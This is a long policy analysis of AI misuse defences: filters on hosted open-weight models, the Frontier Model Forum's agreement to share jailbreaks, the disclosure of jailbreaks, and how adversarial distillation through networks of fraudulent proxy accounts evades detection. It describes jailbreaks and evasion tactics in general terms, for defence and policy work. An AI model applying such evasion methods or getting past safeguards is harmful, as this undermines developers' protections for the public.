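Anyone can download a frontier open-weight model, but few people own a computer that can run it. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which would need about 1.1 terabytes of memory at one byte each. Many users therefore send requests to a hosting company, and Tse and colleagues list hosting platforms among the places where safeguards can still work.

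A host can put a text filter in front of an open-weight model just as a closed provider does, and some developers publish filter models for others to use. Because the filter is separate from the model, it keeps working even if a customer has retrained the model and removed its refusals. The host can also monitor and suspend accounts, and could share signals with other companies. Hosts could therefore take part in a joint defence on nearly the same terms as OpenAI or Anthropic.

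There is little direct evidence of how well this works. Fasano and colleagues' comparison of Claude and GLM-5.3 suggests that a host could gain a lot by adding layers of defence to a model like GLM-5.3. But the two models differ in their refusal training as well as their filters, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of filtering.

Even an excellent filter checks only the requests sent to the host that runs it. A refused customer can move to a less careful host, or rent processors by the hour and run the model there, where the hardware's owner may never see the requests. Hosts that sell access to the same model also compete mainly on price and convenience, so a host that filters strictly could lose legitimate customers to one that does not. Filters at the largest hosts would probably stop casual misuse and add some work for everyone else, but they would hinder a well-funded group much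 less.

### The case for publishing weights

The properties that make open-weight models hard to control also make them useful. Outside researchers can examine a model's internal calculations, which they generally cannot do through an API, and check the developer's claims about it. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, whose release let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. Much of the research on tampering also depends on access to weights.

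Open models also help defenders. A hospital or a power company can run one on its own machines to look for flaws, without sending confidential code to another company or having a closed provider's filter block legitimate work by mistake. Fasano and colleagues, who criticize GLM-5.3's release, accept that its abilities can help defenders too.

Open weights also reduce dependence on a few firms. When Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, all its customers lost access, including those who had done nothing wrong. Customers who have already downloaded a model cannot lose access this way. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. It also describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal.

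Models for these purposes can be far less capable than frontier models, so a cautious policy on the most dangerous models need not affect them. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to models near the frontier for a similar reason. The trade-off is harder in security research, because defenders want the same advanced abilities as attackers.

### What one more release adds

Supporters of open weights often argue that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of existing models and other tools. If an attacker could easily get the same help elsewhere, blocking the release would sacrifice its benefits and prevent very little harm. Tse and colleagues accept this reasoning up to a point, and recommend lighter checks for models well below the frontier. They also say most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what is already available.

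What a new open-weight model adds to attackers' abilities should be measured against what they can already get from closed models with safeguards on. Suppose the open model matches the raw ability of a closed one. Its release adds little if the closed model's safeguards are easy to break, but a great deal if they are strong, because attackers did not have free access to that ability before.

Small increases in attackers' effectiveness can also accumulate. If each of ten successive releases makes an attacker 5 per cent more effective than the one before, together they make the attacker about 63 per cent more effective (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically as well as each release. This accumulation is a strong argument against always using the latest open model as the baseline. The argument is weaker if defences improve at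 the same rate, because the more effective attackers then face better-protected targets.

Closed providers can apply the same reasoning to their own filters. Once an open model can do a task well, blocking that task on a hosted service mainly stops people who cannot run the open model or do not think to use it, while still wrongly blocking legitimate users. Strict filters protect the public more when they cover abilities that open models still lack. Given how far open models currently lag behind closed ones, providers would have to revise the list of those abilities every few months.

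## The Frontier Model Forum's agreement to share jailbreaks and threats

Providers can repair a hosted model at any time, so a jailbreak that one company finds is useful to every other company whose model has the same weakness. In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement that lets them exchange such findings.

The idea of sharing jailbreaks and threats through a forum dates from 2023, when leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), one commitment concerned a forum that could share information on emerging risks, "such as attempts to circumvent safeguards". Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

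### What the members can share

The Forum worked on the agreement for about a year. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says the Forum consulted the companies' experts and lawyers to decide what they could share and to set up legal protections. Sharing is voluntary. The Forum's policy brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as participants in May 2026.

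The agreement covers three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws that could undermine a model's safety or security, such as a jailbreak that gets past a company's biology filter. Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate a model. For example, a company might share the internet addresses from which a group tried to steal its model's parameters. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm. If a company found in testing that its new model could plan an attack on a power grid, it could warn the others to test their models for the same ability.

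It is unclear whether the agreement would have helped company B with the ransomware user who came from company A. A jailbreak attempt on company A's model would count as an attempt to manipulate it, but a plain request for ransomware that the model refused might not. The Forum lists "potential threat actors" among its examples, and it had earlier briefed members on lessons from OpenAI's reports about malicious users. But it has not described any routine sharing of information about banned accounts.

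The agreement also limits how a company can use information it receives. The brief sets out nine permitted uses, which the examples below illustrate.

| Permitted use | Example |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Building a profile of a group that attacks AI models |
| Safe development of models | Creating training examples that close a known gap in a model's refusals |
| Incident response | Planning in advance for a particular kind of attack |
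| Model evaluations | Adding a shared jailbreak to a company's safety tests |
| Safeguards | Improving a filter against a known method of attack |
| Safety research | Studying why one jailbreak works on several models |
| Safety guidance | Changing an internal policy on safety checks |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Looking for accounts that behave like known attackers |
| Vulnerability assessments | Checking whether a company's own systems have the same flaw |

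These uses cover nearly everything a safety team does, and the main exclusion is commercial use. A company that learns of a rival model's dangerous new ability may test its own models for it, but may not use the information to build a more capable product. This rule would be hard to enforce, because engineers cannot forget what they have read, and the Forum has not said publicly how it would detect a breach.

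### From one company's discovery to another company's filter

Nobody has published an account of one company warning another about a jailbreak and the second company changing its filter in response. The closest documented case came before the agreement, when Anthropic published several jailbreaking vulnerabilities and the Forum helped notify researchers at other companies. The table combines that case with the Forum's later statements to show how the process probably works.

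| Step | Confirmed or inferred |
|---|---|
| A company learns of a jailbreak | Confirmed by Anthropic's publications |
| It decides to share the jailbreak and removes customer data and trade secrets | Inferred; the Forum says only that its system protects intellectual property |
| Researchers at other members receive it through a confidential channel | Confirmed in general; members have shared whole collections of jailbreaks |
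| A recipient tries it on its own model | Inferred; the agreement allows this |
| If it works, the recipient changes its filter and tests again | Inferred; the agreement allows this |
| The recipient's safeguards improve | Reported by the Forum without an example |

To block a shared jailbreak, the recipient would probably need to generate many variations of the prompt and train its filter on them, since an attacker could reword a prompt that was simply added to a list. The training would also need to include similar but harmless requests to limit false positives. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. If so, one shared jailbreak could protect a recipient against many others. Google is less optimistic, and has said that fixing such problems takes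 long-term work across several disciplines.

A recipient also has to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. The Forum has since proposed a common severity rating, as *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November.

Companies also cannot share a jailbreak they never hear about. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined the policies of 264 companies and found that 36 per cent gave outsiders no way to report a flaw. Many of the others excluded jailbreaks. Google and Meta, both Forum members, exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Someone who finds a way past Gemini's safeguards can press a "thumbs-down" button, but cannot use it to explain the method or find out whether anyone has read the report.

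OpenAI and Anthropic pay outside researchers for some jailbreaks but make them sign non-disclosure agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say these agreements leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. The company that received the report could presumably still pass it on through the Forum, but other companies would then depend on it to do so. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 explicitly lets researchers tell other affected companies.

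### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response. Suppose someone uses a jailbreak to get a model's help with an attack on a water company. In incident response, the provider urgently contains the damage, such as by blocking the jailbreak, suspending the account and finding out what happened. In incident reporting, it formally notifies a public authority, usually because a law requires this once an event meets certain criteria. Information sharing is a continuing exchange between companies, researchers and governments, which should ideally let other providers fix the weakness before anyone exploits it.

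Mandatory reporting and voluntary sharing need different rules. A regulator needs reports that are consistent enough to compare, while a safety team may want to hear about a problem straight away, even if it is only half understood. The Frontier Model Forum deals only with voluntary sharing, and said at a May 2026 workshop of NIST, the US standards agency, that it was not involved in mandatory reporting.

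The Forum fears that badly designed reporting laws could make companies share less. If telling other members about a jailbreak created a duty to report it to a regulator, a company could avoid that duty by keeping quiet. A law with a very broad definition of "incident" could also discourage sharing, because it would turn near misses and false alarms into legal matters. The regulator would also receive so many minor reports that it might overlook a serious one.

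The argument is plausible, but the Forum's members would have to file the reports themselves, so they have an interest in narrow rules. Voluntary sharing also cannot replace mandatory reporting, since a company can leave out whatever embarrasses it most. Lawmakers could address much of the Forum's concern by basing the duty to report on the harm done, whether or not the company had told anyone else. Companies would then still share voluntarily any jailbreak that a tester found and nobody misused.

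The Forum has warned against reporting deadlines that assume a company already knows the cause of an incident. The European Union's code of practice for AI partly addresses this concern by letting companies give the full explanation later. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades developers' safety practices, companies that sign the code must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

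### Why a company might keep a jailbreak to itself

Even without any fear of regulators, a company may gain by receiving information and giving none. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, analysed this problem with a model of two companies, i and j. Each company chooses its security spending to make its total expected cost as low as possible. For company i, that cost is

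Pᵢ(xᵢ, θⱼxⱼ) × Lᵢ + xᵢ.

Here xᵢ is what company i spends on security and Lᵢ is what it would lose in a breach. The other company spends xⱼ and shares a fraction θⱼ of the resulting information. Pᵢ is the probability of a breach at company i, which falls as company i spends more or receives more information.

In the simplest version of the model, information from the other company is a perfect substitute for a company's own spending. Suppose companies A and B would each spend $10 million working alone, and each now shares half of what it learns. Each then spends about $6.7 million and receives information worth about $3.3 million, so both are as secure as before at two thirds of the cost.

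If company A then stops sharing, company B has to go back to spending $10 million. Company A still gets half the benefit of that spending, so it needs to spend only $5 million itself, which saves it a further $1.7 million. Company B now gets nothing from the arrangement and has no reason to continue, so both companies end up spending $10 million again.

Gordon and colleagues conclude that companies will not share information unless they are rewarded for it. They cite a 2002 survey in which fewer than 10 per cent of respondents said they reported security incidents to their industry's information-sharing centre, and about 48 per cent said they told nobody.

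Sharing can also reduce each company's own effort. In the model, companies that receive useful information usually spend less on their own security, and never spend more. Their total costs always fall, but their security can rise or fall. AI companies might similarly search less hard for jailbreaks because they expect to hear about them from each other.

Gordon and colleagues' prediction that companies will share nothing is too pessimistic for the Forum, whose members have shared some information. Their model has each company decide only once whether to share, but six companies that deal with each other for years can stop helping a member that never contributes, provided that they can see who contributes. A company that has already found a jailbreak for its own purposes can also pass it on with little extra effort. However, Gordon and colleagues assumed that a company does not profit from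 a breach at a competitor. An AI company might win customers if a rival's safeguards failed publicly, which would give it a reason to withhold information.

Admitting a weakness carries further risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing, so a universal jailbreak is embarrassing. A written record that a company knew about a risk could also help someone sue it for negligence later. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the mere possibility of a competition-law case can also put companies off working together.

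If a working jailbreak leaked, attackers could use it until companies fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and attacks. They also warn that researchers without a good way to report a jailbreak may publish it or sell it on a black market. Sharing through the Forum is much safer than either, but each company that holds a copy is another place it could leak from. If each of six companies independently had a 2 per cent chance of leaking a collection in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 11 per cent.

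### What the narrow scope solves

The Forum deliberately limited the agreement to a few serious risks and a small group of companies. The limits on use partly address the concern about helping rivals, because recipients are not allowed to use a warning to improve their products. But a rival can still save money on safety research, which is the problem Gordon and colleagues describe. The Forum has not announced any payment for useful contributions or penalty for making none. Its main protection is a membership condition, listed in its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), that companies must have "clear intentions to contribute".

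Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each member for the losses that others suffer, in return for a fixed subsidy, so that it has a reason to prevent breaches everywhere. This would be difficult to apply to AI because much of the harm from a jailbreak would fall on the public and be hard to price.

Confidentiality makes it less embarrassing to admit a weakness. A company can tell five competitors' safety teams about a jailbreak without telling its customers or the press. The legal risk may remain, since a confidentiality agreement does not necessarily keep documents out of court. Confidentiality also prevents the public from learning which companies have serious problems and how quickly they fix them.

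Restricting the agreement to six companies lowers the chance of a leak, and focusing on severe risks gives members fewer messages to read. But the restriction could make a leak more harmful to companies outside the group, because they would learn about the jailbreak at the same time as attackers, when members might already have fixed it.

### What the sharing has achieved

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* said that members had "successfully shared" the kinds of information the agreement covers, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had supported their efforts to improve their models. By May, the Forum was making the stronger claim that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

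Neither document describes a particular improvement. The Forum has not published how many jailbreaks members have shared, how quickly recipients responded or whether any outside auditor has checked the results. The annual report describes the agreement but gives no figures for its use. The Future of Life Institute wrote in November 2025 that details of how companies implement and use the agreement were "unclear".

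The Forum's statements are reasonable evidence that sharing takes place, because six companies would know if it did not. They are much weaker evidence that sharing makes models safer. The Forum's board consists of one executive from each member, so the participating companies govern the body that reports on their success. The Forum is also small, with operating revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year, which may limit its ability to check results.

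Keeping the jailbreaks secret is sensible, but that does not explain the lack of overall figures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked for information on how much companies use the channel. A simple count of shared jailbreaks would not be very helpful, since a thousand variations on one weak jailbreak could matter less than a single universal one. More informative figures would be how many shared jailbreaks also worked on another member's model, and how long they kept working after the warning. The Forum could publish both without describing any jailbreak or naming a company.

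The Forum's most specific claims are about materials it has developed with the shared information, including guidance on how models should answer biology and cybersecurity requests that have both harmless and dangerous uses, and datasets for testing those answers. Shared tests could help companies find the same weaknesses even if they stop exchanging jailbreaks, but the Forum has not reported how members' models perform on them.

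Sixteen months after the agreement, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* showed that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was far easier to break than the models from Anthropic and OpenAI. All three companies belong to the Forum, and the attacks that worked were of known kinds. This is some indirect evidence that membership did not ensure that one company's defences reached another.

This does not show that the agreement failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro might have been even weaker without it. Google may also have received useful warnings but decided that stricter filters would block too many legitimate users. The agreement gives companies access to information but doesn't require them to act on it.

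Some members have also publicly committed to sharing information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's promise to use bodies such as the Forum to share threat patterns, and to share responses "where appropriate". The assessment gave Amazon 75 per cent for its commitments to share information with other companies and governments. This score rates the promises in Amazon's safety framework, not how much the company has shared.

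### The companies outside

SpaceX, which developed the weakest model in FAR.AI's test, does not belong to the Forum. The Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that SpaceX's AI business, then called xAI, systematically shared information about model failures with other companies. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon and received only an automated reply.

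The main Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (which makes GLM-5.3), are also outside the Forum. Chinese rules require them to report certain incidents and misuse to the authorities, but those rules mainly concern unlawful content and do not provide a way to report to other developers. Nvidia, which publishes open-weight models, is not a member either. It leads a separate security alliance of more than 30 companies. Uko (2026) reported in July, in *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*, that those three companies had not joined.

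The Forum's membership rules make it difficult to bring in the companies that most need help. A member must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale and have a record of taking safety seriously. That record gives existing members a reason to trust a newcomer with dangerous information. But because of the weakest-link problem, the public may gain most when a company with poor safeguards improves them, and such a company may not qualify.

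Sharing with Chinese companies could also raise legal problems. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, asked the US government to clarify what companies may share under competition and export control law.

The Forum could send outsiders a warning without giving them access to everything. In February 2026, it said it intended to test sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still "working to expand", and in June Meserole listed the same six members. In September, its *Publications* page showed no new members and no results from a test with outsiders. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning another body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, but that body is meant to set standards and would not extend the agreement.

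An independent organisation could reach more companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose one that would accept jailbreaks from any vetted researcher, warn all the affected developers at once and give them a limited time to fix the problem before the researcher could discuss the finding publicly. Companies would no longer decide alone whether their competitors hear about a problem. But the organisation would hold many unfixed jailbreaks, so it would need very strong security, and it would have to decide whether to trust a developer with a poor safety record.

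Governments could also run a channel. The US government's AI Action Plan calls for a centre to share information about AI security threats, but *AI Integrity* (2026) notes that the plan covers critical infrastructure companies that use AI but not frontier model developers, and recommends including developers, data centre operators and national security agencies. Meserole would rather strengthen existing channels, because building on trusted relationships is faster than creating new institutions. That is probably right for the six companies that already have such relationships, but it does little to help developers without them.

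## Sharing data on model copying, and what competition law allows

The Forum's members say little in public about the jailbreaks they share, but more about adversarial distillation, the unauthorised copying of a model through its outputs. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI named companies they accuse of copying their models, and the White House promised to help US developers coordinate a response.

### How distillation works

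Distillation transfers abilities from a stronger "teacher" model to a "student" model. The student's developer sends the teacher many prompts, collects the answers and trains the student to give similar ones. The developer can also have the teacher grade the student's own answers and use the grades to train the student. This costs far less than developing the same abilities independently.

Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers, and some open licences let outsiders do the same. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses "adversarial" for cases that often involve hidden access and a breach of the developer's terms. Legitimate and adversarial requests can look the same. An analyst who asks a model for a careful data analysis is an ordinary customer, but Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026)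 describes variations of such a prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

### Whether a copy keeps the original's safeguards

A company cannot copy a provider's filters or account monitoring by collecting its model's answers. A student model can learn to refuse requests as the original does, but only if refusals appear in its training data, and a company that wants a better coding model will mostly collect code. Anthropic concludes that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum warns that they can keep strong coding abilities while learning little of the original's safety training.

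This reasoning is plausible, but neither document reports an experiment comparing a distilled model's safeguards with its teacher's. Anthropic later tested GLM-5.3 and found weak safeguards, but the tests did not show that distillation caused them. The model's developer, Z.ai, was not among the companies that Anthropic accused in February.

A student model's developer can also add its own safeguards, as it would have to for a model trained without copying. The main danger is therefore that distillation may bring dangerous abilities sooner to companies that safeguard them poorly or publish their models' weights. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) cites testimony from the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, that US models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and now lead by four to six, partly because of distillation. Those figures do not separate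 the effect of copying from that of the foreign companies' own research.

### The accusations of 2026

Accusations of model copying began in January 2025, when OpenAI and Microsoft alleged that the Chinese company DeepSeek had copied from ChatGPT to build its R1 model. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic reported that three campaigns against Claude had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and about 150,000, less than 1 per cent of the total, to DeepSeek.

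Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through network addresses and other technical traces. Data attached to some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times. The MiniMax campaign was still running when Anthropic detected it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

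These details make the accusation fairly convincing, and other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. But the evidence comes from Anthropic's logs, and outsiders cannot tell how many of the 16 million exchanges were used to train a model rather than for ordinary work. Fortune (2026) also raised the question of where standard industry practice begins.

The Forum published its distillation brief on the same day as Anthropic's report, without accusing any company by name. In April, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were pooling data on the attacks. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from FDD, a Washington national security research institute, says they planned to do this through the Forum. It calls the plan a strong first step but predicts that competition law will hamper it.

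Later that month, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote in a memo that foreign groups were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to distil American models. Kratsios has also said that Moonshot distilled Claude Fable while developing its Kimi K3 model, according to Just Security. At the end of September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. The accusation matters particularly for open-weight models, because Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is now the leading one.

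In September, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that the Chinese government had threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

### Resold access

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies it accused went through proxy services, which resell access to American models. These services spread their traffic over large networks of fraudulent accounts, some on third-party cloud platforms. When a provider bans one account, another replaces it. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

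Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach in legitimate work. The volume looks suspicious only once a provider recognises that the accounts belong together.

A developer can also buy records of conversations that other people have had with a model. Martindale considers this much harder to stop than direct attacks. The buyer doesn't need an account that the provider could ban.

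Proxy services also contribute to ordinary misuse. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre named illegal resellers as one source of the cheap model access behind recent cyberattacks. A provider that helps its competitors identify a reseller's accounts could therefore hinder both companies that copy models and some attackers.

### What pooled data can reveal

Suppose a company wants to distil models from three providers. It opens 30 accounts at each provider and pays for all 90 with ten cards, so each card pays for three accounts at each provider. If each provider investigates only cards that pay for more than five accounts, none of them will notice anything. If the three compare records, they will find that every card pays for nine accounts, which is above the threshold.

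Other kinds of data can work in the same way, as these invented examples show.

| Data | What one provider sees | What several providers see together |
|---|---|---|
| Payment details | A card that pays for three accounts | The same card paying for accounts at three competing companies |
| Network addresses | A few customers behind one address | The address appearing in suspicious traffic at every company |
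| Query patterns | A customer with many similar coding questions | The same questions, slightly reworded, going to every leading model |
| Timing | A group of accounts that stops after a ban | The same traffic starting at another company the next day |

The companies could exchange some of these records in unreadable form. Just Security cites a proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a research institute, that includes sharing "hashed prompts". A hash is a code computed from a text, so two companies can compare hashes to check whether they received the same prompt without revealing it. But an ordinary hash changes completely if the sender alters a single word, so this method would miss reworded prompts. Even hashed data about users raises privacy questions.

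Matches in pooled data can also be false alarms. FAR.AI's tests of four competing models might look very much like distillation, and a business that tests several models before choosing one would produce a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Companies would therefore need to treat a match as a reason to investigate, and to give legitimate testers a way to identify themselves.

### Where competition law becomes a problem

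American competition (antitrust) law restricts agreements between competitors. Courts treat some, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves, and judge many others by weighing their harm to competition against their benefits to it. According to Just Security, public safety arguments do not fare well in that weighing.

A list of network addresses that sent suspicious traffic has little to do with prices. The risk to competition rises as the shared data becomes more detailed. A full record of a suspicious account could show what the customer buys, how much and at what price, and a competitor could use this to set its own prices or win the customer over.

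Acting together is legally riskier than sharing data. If three companies agree to refuse the same customer, the customer can call this a boycott. If they agree to release new models only to trusted partners at first, so that nobody can copy them quickly, a court could treat that as an agreement to restrict supply.

In testimony that Just Security quotes, Meserole said that competition law had forced the Forum's members to be "fairly conservative" even in discussing how to identify distillation. He said they had not discussed at all how to counter it.

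### The 2014 statement

In 2014, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal competition law, found that lawyers were advising companies against sharing information on cyber threats with competitors. The agencies responded with a joint statement that antitrust law should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing".

The statement deals mainly with technical data, such as network addresses and the signatures that identify known attacks. According to FDD, it makes an exception for information that might reveal business details or affect prices. AI companies can therefore be fairly comfortable sharing the addresses behind fraudulent accounts, but much less comfortable sharing data on customers' payments and usage. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market advocacy group, told the agencies in May that the statement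 does not adequately cover flaws particular to AI, such as jailbreaks.

A statement of enforcement policy also does not stop private plaintiffs from suing or protect companies from claims under state law. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a private suit from September that accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow down AI development at the expense of paying subscribers. The suit does not concern distillation data, but it could easily make the companies' lawyers more cautious about any kind of joint work.

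The agencies have also reduced their general guidance. In December 2024, they withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors but left the 2014 statement in force. They asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026. By August they had issued no guidance on AI security. A company can ask either agency for an opinion on a specific plan, but the answer often takes months, and a network of fraudulent accounts can change within days.

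### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Congress gave companies firmer protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the Act, private companies do not violate antitrust law when they share certain information about cyber threats, or help each other deal with them, for cybersecurity purposes. Because this protection is in the statute, companies can also rely on it when private plaintiffs sue them.

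The Act may do little against distillation. An attempt to break into a company's servers and steal a model's weights would resemble the attacks Congress had in mind. But a distiller usually sends requests through the normal service and receives normal answers, so the wrong may lie in using false identities and breaking the terms of service rather than in a break-in. Just Security concludes that the Act does not cover the new AI risks. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) likewise finds that sharing information about AI threats has no protection equivalent to the one for cyber threats.

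The Act may soon expire. It has lapsed several times in the past two years, and Congress has renewed it for short periods, most recently until 11 December 2026. On 8 December, the House introduced a spending bill that would extend it to 19 March 2027 (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew the Act through 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The Trump administration also supports a multi-year renewal. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), the main obstacle has been Rand Paul, the outgoing chair of the responsible Senate committee, who insists on adding a provision about speech. Even a long renewal would not settle the question of distillation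 unless Congress also changed what the Act covers.

### The proposed information-sharing centre

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Several industries already have such centres, which collect warnings from members and pass them on. FDD expects the AI centre to let companies share information about threats with each other and the government. But the plan leaves out frontier model developers, so the government would have to add them before they could take part.

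An information-sharing centre would give companies a place to share information, but it would not change what they may lawfully share. It could reduce the legal risk in practice if its staff removed commercial details before passing reports on. In February 2026, an official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the US Department of Homeland Security, said there was no timeline for setting up the centre.

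The White House has since started a similar group, in which AI developers and providers of essential services share information about software vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Sharing this information could help a power company repair its systems, but it is a different task from comparing suspicious accounts at Anthropic and OpenAI. The cybersecurity agency was missing from the White House's AI task force in November. In Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026), experts said the agency's absence could make it harder to work with infrastructure operators.

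### A bill written for AI

In July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill to fill the gap. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies share information and help each other deal with listed AI security risks. These include distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or by companies under their control, where it poses a significant threat to national security. The list also includes AI that substantially helps someone build or use chemical, biological or offensive cyber weapons. The bill might therefore cover a warning about the ransomware user whom company A banned.

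A company relying on the exemption in court would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with such a risk. The U.S. Senate bill allows other purposes only if they make up an insubstantial part of the action. This condition is hard to apply to distillation, because a company that stops a copy also protects its own sales. A court would have to decide whether that benefit was a purpose or only a side effect.

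The bill does not permit companies to exchange information on prices or costs, or to organise a boycott. Two providers could clearly tell each other about a fraudulent account, but it is less clear whether they could agree in advance to both close it. It would be safer, though slower, for each company to examine the evidence and decide separately.

A second exemption covers agreements to delay or limit the release, use or development of AI in order to reduce the listed risks. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department beforehand. The government could still ask a court to stop any joint action likely to increase the risks overall.

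Just Security argues that these conditions make abuse highly unlikely, but people who helped develop the proposal wrote the analysis. Congress has not passed the bill. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also, at one point earlier in the year, secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill.

### Protecting the public or protecting a market

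The companies asking for help against distillation have a lot of money at stake. Many leading Chinese models are free or cost less than American ones. The three campaigns against Claude mainly targeted commercially valuable abilities, such as coding and the use of software tools. Anthropic did not report that any of them targeted knowledge of weapons. It also used its findings to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which would hold back the same competitors.

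Some US officials distrust AI companies' requests for antitrust exemptions. In *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Godoy (2026) reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said companies were seeking regulations that would "insulate their incumbency from challenge", and that adding an antitrust exemption should make everyone "deeply suspicious". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a similar response from the administration. Both responses concerned a request to slow AI development together, not to pool data on fraudulent accounts.

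The case for cooperation holds even if the companies' motives are self-interested. A model that is good at writing and running code may also be good at attacking software, so a copy made for profit can still be dangerous, especially if its developer publishes the weights. Meserole went too far, though, in telling Congress that any effort to secure critical infrastructure would be ineffective without a parallel effort against distillation. Standard security practice would have stopped nearly all the AI-assisted attacks that the National Cyber Security Centre had seen, whatever model the attackers used.

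The objection is much stronger against jointly delaying models than against sharing data. Companies that compare payment cards and network addresses can still compete on price, quality and release dates, while a joint delay removes part of that competition and may harm customers. Congress could therefore protect the exchange of technical data without accepting the case for a coordinated slowdown. The sponsors put both in one bill, which may have made the data-sharing provisions harder to pass than they would be on their own.

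Even a narrow exemption could harm competition if companies used it carelessly. If three providers wrongly suspected a small American developer of distillation, the developer might lose access to all the leading models at once. It would need to know why, and someone independent of its competitors would need to review the decision.

### Why copying produced visible cooperation

Disclosing distillation is less embarrassing for a company than disclosing a jailbreak, which means admitting that its safeguards failed. A company whose model was distilled can present itself as the victim of a theft, and its complaint also implies that the model is worth copying. The accused companies are foreign and do not belong to the Forum, so members can discuss them without embarrassing each other.

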